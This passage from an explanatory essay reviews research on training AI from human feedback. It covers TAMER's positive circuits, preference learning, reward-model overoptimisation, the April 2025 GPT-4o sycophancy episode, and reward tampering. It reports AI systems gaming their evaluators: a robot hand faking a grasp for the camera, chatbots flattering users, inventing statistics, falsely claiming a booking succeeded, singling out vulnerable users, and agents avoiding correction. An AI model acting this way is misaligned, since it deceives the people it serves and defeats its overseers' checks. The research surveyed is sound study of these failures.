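Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. With γ = 1, no finite reward for reaching the door can fix it. The trainer could in principle scold the robot enough that no circuit earned positive net reward, but they thought this would be very unnatural for a person. The robot is like the email assistant that upsets clients to calm them, except that the robot can discover its trick without understanding its trainer.

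To test the idea, they used recorded signals from 19 people who had trained agents on the mountain car task, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each trainer's signals. A reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised each model's predicted praise under 15 discount factors, with 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps each.

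At γ = 1, the cars ended up with the worst possible performance under all 19 models, and at γ = 0.99 under 18 of them. Knox and Stone watched the cars under five of the models at γ = 1, and all five were going round in circuits. Under every model, the cars also collected more predicted praise at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. They often drove well at first and got worse as they learned, because they were getting better at collecting praise.

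Knox and Stone acknowledge a weakness in this test. The 19 people had trained short-sighted agents and might have praised far-sighted ones differently. In later user studies, people trained agents with the discount factor being tested. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone conclude that these studies support a short horizon for tasks that end at a goal.

They also found that they could avoid the problem by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. Reaching the goal then no longer cut off the praise, and an algorithm they call VI-TAMER could learn successfully from human signals with a long horizon. But praise caused trouble again when the algorithm mostly updated its estimates for situations close to the agent's current one. They expected more complex problems to require this kind of updating. The article reuses material from the 2012 paper and from Knox and Stone's *Learning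 Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, so the three publications aren't three independent confirmations.

They wanted a long horizon because an agent with γ = 0 learns which moves the trainer likes, but not the goal those moves serve. If somebody blocks the usual path to the door, that agent can rely only on its predictions about individual moves. An agent with a long horizon that values getting out can look for another path, and might find a better one than the trainer knew about.

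### Praise as a comparison

Trainers also raise their standards as the agent improves. Knox and Stone recognised this in 2008 and chose a learning method that gives recent signals more weight. "Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" (2017), which introduced the COACH algorithm, found that whether people praise or criticise an action depends on how the agent currently behaves. COACH therefore treats a signal as an advantage, which is the value of the action minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour. If an action is worth 6 and the usual behaviour is worth 4, the signal is +2. Once the usual behaviour is worth 7, the same action gets −1.

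A signal like this is a judgement of a choice, and treating it as an ordinary reward is risky. Exact judgements would do no harm. Measured against the best possible behaviour, the best action in each state scores 0 and every worse action scores below 0, so a robot gains nothing by going in circles. But if the trainer's generosity or an error in the model makes every score slightly too high, the robot can again gain by circling. The agent's safety then depends on where the zero point is, which people don't think about when they press a button.

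### Choosing between two clips

TAMER needs a person to watch the agent throughout its training. This is practical for a few games of Tetris, but deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, presented a method that needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience.

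The system in the 2017 experiments runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a person sees pairs of short video clips of the agent's behaviour and, for each pair, chooses the better clip, declares a tie, or says that she can't tell. The third trains a neural network, the learned evaluator, to predict rewards that fit all the choices collected so far. When selecting pairs to show, the system gives priority to those on which several copies of this network disagree.

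The person only compares clips, but the agent needs a number for each step. To get from one to the other, the researchers assume that each step has a hidden score r̂, and that the person tends to prefer the clip with the higher total:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σr̂ over A) / [exp(Σr̂ over A) + exp(Σr̂ over B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Suppose clip A has three steps with predicted scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, and clip B has three steps with scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The totals are 2 and 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks A is e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. If A's total were 3 higher than B's, the chance would be about 95%.

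Training then penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. If she picks B, the adjustment raises the scores of the steps in B and lowers those in A. Because people make careless mistakes, the researchers assume that 10% of answers are random, which lowers the predicted chance that she picks A from 73% to about 71%.

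Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine where zero lies on the scale of scores, which matters for positive circuits. If the network adds 1 to the score of every step, both totals rise by 3, and the formula's predicted preference doesn't change. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the scores to an average of zero.

They had also removed every ending that depends on the agent's behaviour, such as a robot falling over, because an ending would have given the agent information about the task that no person had supplied. This also meant the agent had no reason to delay reaching a goal, since a constant added to the reward at every step helps all policies equally in a task that never ends. Knox and Stone had reached the same solution in a different way.

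### Who does the looking ahead

The 2017 system uses human judgement quite differently from TAMER or Christiano's own 2014 proposal. An extended version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the instructions given to the contractors who compared the clips. They were to choose the clip "in which better things happen", considering only what they saw in it and not how the agent had got into its situation.

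People judged one or two seconds of results, and the reinforcement learning algorithm took later rewards into account. Its discount factor, γ, was 0.99 for video games and 0.995 for simulated robots. In the games, a reward 100 steps (nearly 7 seconds) away still counted for 37% of its value. The resulting agent is a planner whose rewards come from a model of human judgement. It can pursue a series of moves that no person would have rated highly individually, which is good for performance but removes the protection that a short horizon provides.

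### What a few hours of feedback achieved

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. They hid each task's real reward from the agents and used it only to measure the results. As baselines, they trained some other agents on the real reward and others on artificial comparisons that always favoured the clip with more real reward.

In the robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 artificial comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the real reward, possibly because the learned scores rewarded them earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, human feedback clearly produced better results than artificial feedback, apparently because the contractors had instructions to prefer clips where the robot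 stood upright.

The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. Training on 3,300 artificial comparisons came close to or matched training on the real reward in BeamRider and Pong, but artificial comparisons never did so in Space Invaders or Breakout. With human feedback, the agent didn't get past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training the same learning algorithm on the real reward. The algorithm rarely overtook a car by chance, so it seldom earned the game's points, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

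The method was most useful for tasks that had no existing reward function. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

This is good evidence that a person can train an agent to do something that is easy to judge and hard to specify. It is weaker evidence of exactly how well human feedback compares with the alternatives, because each curve for real human feedback came from a single run. For two of the robotics tasks, a researcher gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

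### A stale evaluator and a hidden hand

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, then trained the agent against a learned evaluator that never changed. In Pong, some of the resulting agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

The comparisons in this case were artificial and came from the game's real score, so no human had been fooled. At the start of training, the agent plays badly, so the evaluator is trained only on bad play and learns only part of the real reward. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that were not in the evaluator's training data, and maximises scores that no longer mean much there. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

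A simulated robot hand failed in another way. It was meant to grasp an object while people judged it through a camera, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. Feedback throughout training would not fix this if people kept judging from the same camera, because the learned evaluator was correctly predicting their mistaken judgements. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for people to judge depth.

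OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators. The hand did not have to intend to deceive, because training reinforced positions that looked like a grasp. Giving the evaluator better information helped, but a shorter horizon probably wouldn't have, because the deceptive position received its good rating immediately.

### A score that rises and then falls

The Pong volleys are anecdotal evidence, and measuring the effect properly would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the humans with a model. The agents were language models from the GPT-3 series, which write a reply to a prompt. The researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in place of the human, and treated its "gold" score as the true score. They used it to label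 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, the researchers optimised replies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged and selects whichever of its n replies the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

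To say how far a policy has moved from its start, Gao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares how likely a reply is under the new policy with how likely it was under the old one, by averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's replies. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand candidates. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score R:

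Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is measured relative to the starting policy's average score, so it begins at zero. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains turn into losses. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). The other curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βd.

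For example, take α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold score is about 0.90 with 10 candidates and 1.25 with 1,000, but it falls to 1.02 with a million. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5. By d = 12.2, it has returned to zero, and the trained policy is no better than the initial one.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its prediction for up to 60,000, so the test included results they hadn't used to choose the formula. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

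### Where the loss comes from

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two versions of this law. One version involves ordinary noise, which misled Arthur in the example of the thousand equally good actions, where all of the apparent gain was error. If the actions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Half of it is real when the true scores and the proxy's errors are normally distributed with the same variance.

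Noise of this kind makes the gain smaller than expected but doesn't turn it into a decline, because half of a growing gain still grows. The researchers link this noise to the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy's score. They attribute the decline, and hence most of β, to the policy producing replies unlike those the proxy learned from, the same kind of failure as in Pong. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, at lengths where longer answers are not always better.

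Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies hardly did better than chance. A larger policy didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, although the researchers compared only two sizes. A common safeguard, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, worked no better in their experiments than stopping early.

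The curves can also be used to estimate the benefit of regularly retraining the evaluator. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, the score predicted by the reinforcement learning formula rises by βd log k. In the example where the score had fallen back to zero at d = 12.2, four stages would bring it to about 6.8. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues hadn't tested either assumption over several rounds. In this calculation, retraining also doesn't remove the losses from noise.

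None of this over-optimisation required planning. The proxy rated each reply as a whole, so a reply can count as a single action, and best-of-n involves no learning from consequences. An agent with a horizon of one step is therefore just as exposed to over-optimisation. The researchers thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

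### How the curves have held up

Developers later found ways to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimise too, and that Gao's reinforcement learning curve fits them when GPT-4's preferences between replies replace the gold score. A correction to discourage long answers didn't remove the over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

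More recent work asks how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer this with a simple mathematical model. Each possible reply has a true score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from its start, and it has M comparisons to learn from. They prove that its average gain can't exceed

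σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use what the comparisons reveal. If K is larger than the logarithm, the comparisons have run out, and moving further risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes feedback a slow way to buy improvement. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 37%.

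The bound holds for any way of fitting the evaluator, but the mathematical model assumes that comparisons give no information about replies that weren't compared. This assumption is harsh, because a real reward model can apply what it learned from old replies to similar new ones.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment similar to Gao's. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 replies, and recorded the highest gold score it reached before any decline. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) fitted the results with an R² of 0.992, but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). The square root's advantage was statistically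 significant only for the larger proxies trained on noise-free comparisons. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every case.

The trend held when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues mention earlier methods that reduce over-optimisation, such as combining several reward models or scoring uncertain replies pessimistically. They expect the problem to get worse with long-running agents, but their experiments only selected or reweighted replies that an unchanged language model had already written. They leave tests with trained policies and human judges to future work.

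In these experiments and in Gao's, the gold score is correct by definition, so the only possible error is the proxy's failure to predict it. Without human judges, the experiments cannot show cases like the robot hand, where the judges themselves were fooled. Gao and colleagues cite the hand as an example of what their setup leaves out. If a chatbot's reply got a high gold score through flattery, the experiment would record it as a real improvement.

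## Chatbots trained on user approval

Most chatbots learn from human judgement much as the simulated robots of 2017 did, except that people judge written replies instead of video clips. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each rating covers a whole reply, so the reply counts as a single action. In the standard version, ratings of later replies don't affect its reward.

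RLHF is therefore close to myopic training on approval, and it doesn't stop a single reply from getting a rating it doesn't deserve, most familiarly through sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, often through flattery or agreement. Ratings from ordinary users make the problem worse, because someone who clicks a thumbs-up may only be reacting to a pleasant reply, whereas the email assistant's manager was supposed to think about the next four weeks before giving a mark.

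### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users complained that the new version was obsequious, according to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The longer of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

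The shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to the longer one, OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

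Giving more weight to user approval can change which reply earns the higher reward. In a hypothetical example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If predicted thumbs-ups have a 20% weight in the total reward and the primary signal has the rest, the candid reply earns more, 0.74 to 0.66. If the weight on thumbs-ups rises to 40%, the flattering reply earns more, 0.72 to 0.68.

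The update had generally done well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

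The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs-ups, preferences between replies and patterns of use, which reflect the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win. Flattery that raised the training reward would probably improve the test results too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

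OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It gave no figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from the effects of the update's other changes, which included fresher data and better use of the information ChatGPT stores about a user. Controlled experiments provide better evidence about causes.

### Do people prefer flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured how five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta responded to their users' opinions. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also gave more positive feedback on a poem or an argument if the user said they liked it.

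To find out whether human judgements encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted this formula to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight αᵢ measures how much the feature matters to people, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability. For example, if A and B differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, people prefer the reply with more of it 56% of the time.

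No feature changed the probability of people preferring a reply by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful replies. Together, the 23 features predicted 71% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

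The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user who states one and asks for a comment. To make the flattering replies, which agreed with the user, as convincing as possible, they used a reward model to help choose each one from 4,096 candidates. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who couldn't look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs, so they probably had less reason than a real user to enjoy the agreement.

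Optimising harder against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, chatbots less often adopted users' wrong answers or repeated their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the chatbot repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback became more biased towards what users liked. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. The reward model chose less sycophantic replies when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored.

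In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. When the objection named a different answer, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later training includes imitating example replies as well as learning from preferences, so ratings may not be the only cause of the behaviour.

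Sycophancy may also be several tendencies rather than one. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the replies identified the kind with 57.8% accuracy, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer of the network onwards. Training that removes one kind might therefore leave the others in place. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but no research on whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

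### Evaluators who approve more mistakes

Besides flattering users, a chatbot might learn to hide its errors from people who are trying to find them. To test this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had 35 paid readers and 10 students of computing or electronics do about 150 hours of checking in total. The readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

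Each group judged answers from a model before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. A pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

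| | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. The reading model became better at defending wrong answers, using invented statistics, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so carelessness does not explain the errors they missed.

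Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training behind these results. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right. When the critics ran the original code themselves, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

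The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rising at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original setup.

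The critics reran only one of the three settings, without human evaluators. In the programming setting, the code had cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the length of the answers. This may have encouraged dense programs, but the critics would be surprised if it explained most of the effect. In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argued that shortened inputs are common outside the richest laboratories, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real evaluators often have no time to read long sources.

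The reading results are therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but better evidence about training with an evaluator who can't check the work. The model learned to persuade a judge that had no access to the passage, and its arguments then persuaded people who had the passage but only three minutes to search it.

### Users who are easy to manipulate

Neither side disputes that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already demonstrated this in a different setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and trained it on the ratings.

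Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had already had safety training. It learned to encourage violence or drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political opinions. In another scenario, it learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking tool had failed, which worked because the user couldn't see the error message. The simulated robot hand had exploited its evaluators' camera angle in the same way.

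In the first version of the experiment, every user rewarded harmful replies. The researchers then limited this to a small share of the users who came to the chatbot for something like therapy. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. It could still recognise them when the descriptions did not say that they were gullible.

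A made-up example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 90% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable users approve of an honest reply, while 10% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users approve of a harmful one. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 88.6% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful replies gets 11.6%. A chatbot that is honest with ordinary users but gives vulnerable users harmful replies gets 90.0%. Training therefore favours the targeted strategy, but overall approval rises by only 1.4 percentage points, which a developer could easily mistake for a small improvement in quality.

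Ordinary benchmarks didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original on toxicity tests and on sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. Adding standard safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved some benchmark scores. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

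Most of this behaviour needed no long-range planning. The therapy and political conversations each contained only one rated reply, so a one-step horizon would have changed nothing. In a third scenario, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This hack takes two steps, so training on immediate ratings alone would not reward the chatbot for the higher ratings that came later. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training. They expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

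The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the smoking scenario in particular was unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad advice. Paid evaluators are harder to target individually, because a model usually knows nothing about who will rate it.

### Rating a reply in hindsight

One response is to delay the rating until the user knows how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose doing this with simulated outcomes, since waiting for real ones is slow and can expose people to harm. After a user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, another language model, which they call the world model, predicts the result. The evaluator sees this result before rating the conversation. If U is the value of the outcome to the user, the two kinds of rating estimate different averages:

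Immediate rating: E[U], using what the user believes after the conversation

Hindsight rating: E[U], using what the world model predicts

A chatbot can raise the first average by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the second this way if the world model makes its predictions without seeing the conversation. The world model may still make errors, though the chatbot's claims don't influence them.

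The researchers tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. The score was 0 if the user bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the user needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the user paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.8.

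When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings from a simulated user, user satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell below zero. In one case, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claimed that two of the three models had it. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did, and both user satisfaction and the true score rose during its training.

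In one study, 200 people made purchases with the help of prewritten replies from one of the two chatbots. They then learned whether the product met their needs and gave a second rating out of 5.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
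| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both chatbots pleased people about equally at first, so a test that measured only initial satisfaction would have missed the difference between them. The benefit of training on hindsight ratings also carried over to a general benchmark, though the effect on sycophancy was small. The original model's sycophancy score was 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings (lower is better). The human study used only ten shopping scenarios, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex decisions may need a more adaptable simulation.

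The main objection is that a hindsight rating is partly an outcome reward, so it also rewards a chatbot that gets a pleasing result by changing what the user wants. Suppose the chatbot persuades a customer that resolution hardly matters and then sells her a poor television. If the simulation includes her new tastes, she will be satisfied a year later and will rate the advice highly. Hiding the conversation from the world model does not prevent this, because the chatbot has changed the customer's tastes rather than distorted the prediction.

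For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues want an evaluator to judge whether an action seems likely to turn out well without consulting an accurate simulator of its results. In one of their experiments, multi-step hacking returned when approval was based on outcomes. The shopping task mostly avoided this danger because each customer's requirement was fixed and the simulation covered a single purchase. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction carries more of this risk because a chatbot that talks to the same person for months has many opportunities to influence what will satisfy them.

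## Decoupled approval: removing the incentive to tamper with feedback

A chatbot that persuades a customer not to care about screen resolution has changed the source of its own ratings. AI safety researchers studied this kind of interference well before modern chatbots, mostly by asking what an ideal reward-maximiser would do. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an outcome if it can do so and the outcome would increase the reward it observes. Wireheading easily meets this test, because the agent's objective depends only on the reward it observes, not on how that reward is produced.

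An agent can interfere with the reward function, the program or person that turns information about the world into a score. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. An agent can also leave the function alone but give it false information. Their example is an imaginary self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving.

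One example of the problem is a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a faulty reward function that gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will set both values to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

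### Judging plans by today's reward function

Schmidhuber met this problem in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. In his solution, which Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimisation, the agent scores every imagined future with the reward function it has now. Let Θₜ be the reward function in force at step t, and suppose the agent is choosing at step k:

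Ordinary: maximise R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

Current reward function: maximise R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Tampering changes the later Θs, which don't appear in the second sum. In the grid world, an agent that currently values only rocks gains nothing by raising the value of diamonds.

The agent's later actions will still follow whatever reward function it has by then. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to prevent any change, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions has no such reason. It doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Even this design requires the reward function to be private, because if other parties could read it, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

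The method doesn't stop an agent from faking its inputs. In a second grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The current reward function counts the pictures as diamonds, so a plan to fake the view scores well. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to what it believes about the world, since an agent that can tell the pictures from real diamonds won't believe it has collected any. The reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. It also has to reward the right thing, which none of these methods guarantees.

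Using a human evaluator also creates a practical obstacle. In his *Alignment Newsletter*, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of an assistant that could overwrite the file containing its satisfaction scores. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the assistant would ask its user beforehand whether overwriting the file is a good idea. But the user can't answer a question about every action, and the assistant has to try some actions to learn.

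These results also describe optimal agents, which training doesn't always produce. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), researchers gave agents a signal for satisfied needs and capped the total reward it could provide, so that solving the task was the best policy at every setting they checked. In both tasks tried, agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, still ended their episodes with their needs satisfied and the task unsolved. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the signal led agents to solve the task again.

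### Feedback that travels through the world

In 2020 a team at DeepMind published two papers on training agents that can tamper with their own feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem and introduces a simulator for it. In the other paper, Uesato and colleagues propose an algorithm and test it in that simulator.

Their model is the corrupt-feedback decision process. In state s the agent takes an action a and also submits a question k, such as "how good would this action be?". The evaluator's true feedback is δ(s, k). Meanwhile the action moves the world to a new state s′, and the feedback passes through a corruption function c on its way back:

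observed feedback = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

The agent learns only from the observed feedback. Its action helps bring about s′, and c depends on s′, so the agent can influence the feedback it observes. A separate true reward, which the agent never sees, measures how well it does the task.

The corruption may be in a person's mind or in a machine. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and subtly changes the program that calculates the firm's profit. Many of the assets are hard to value, so nobody notices. The firm could catch the error by regularly selling everything for cash, but that would be expensive.

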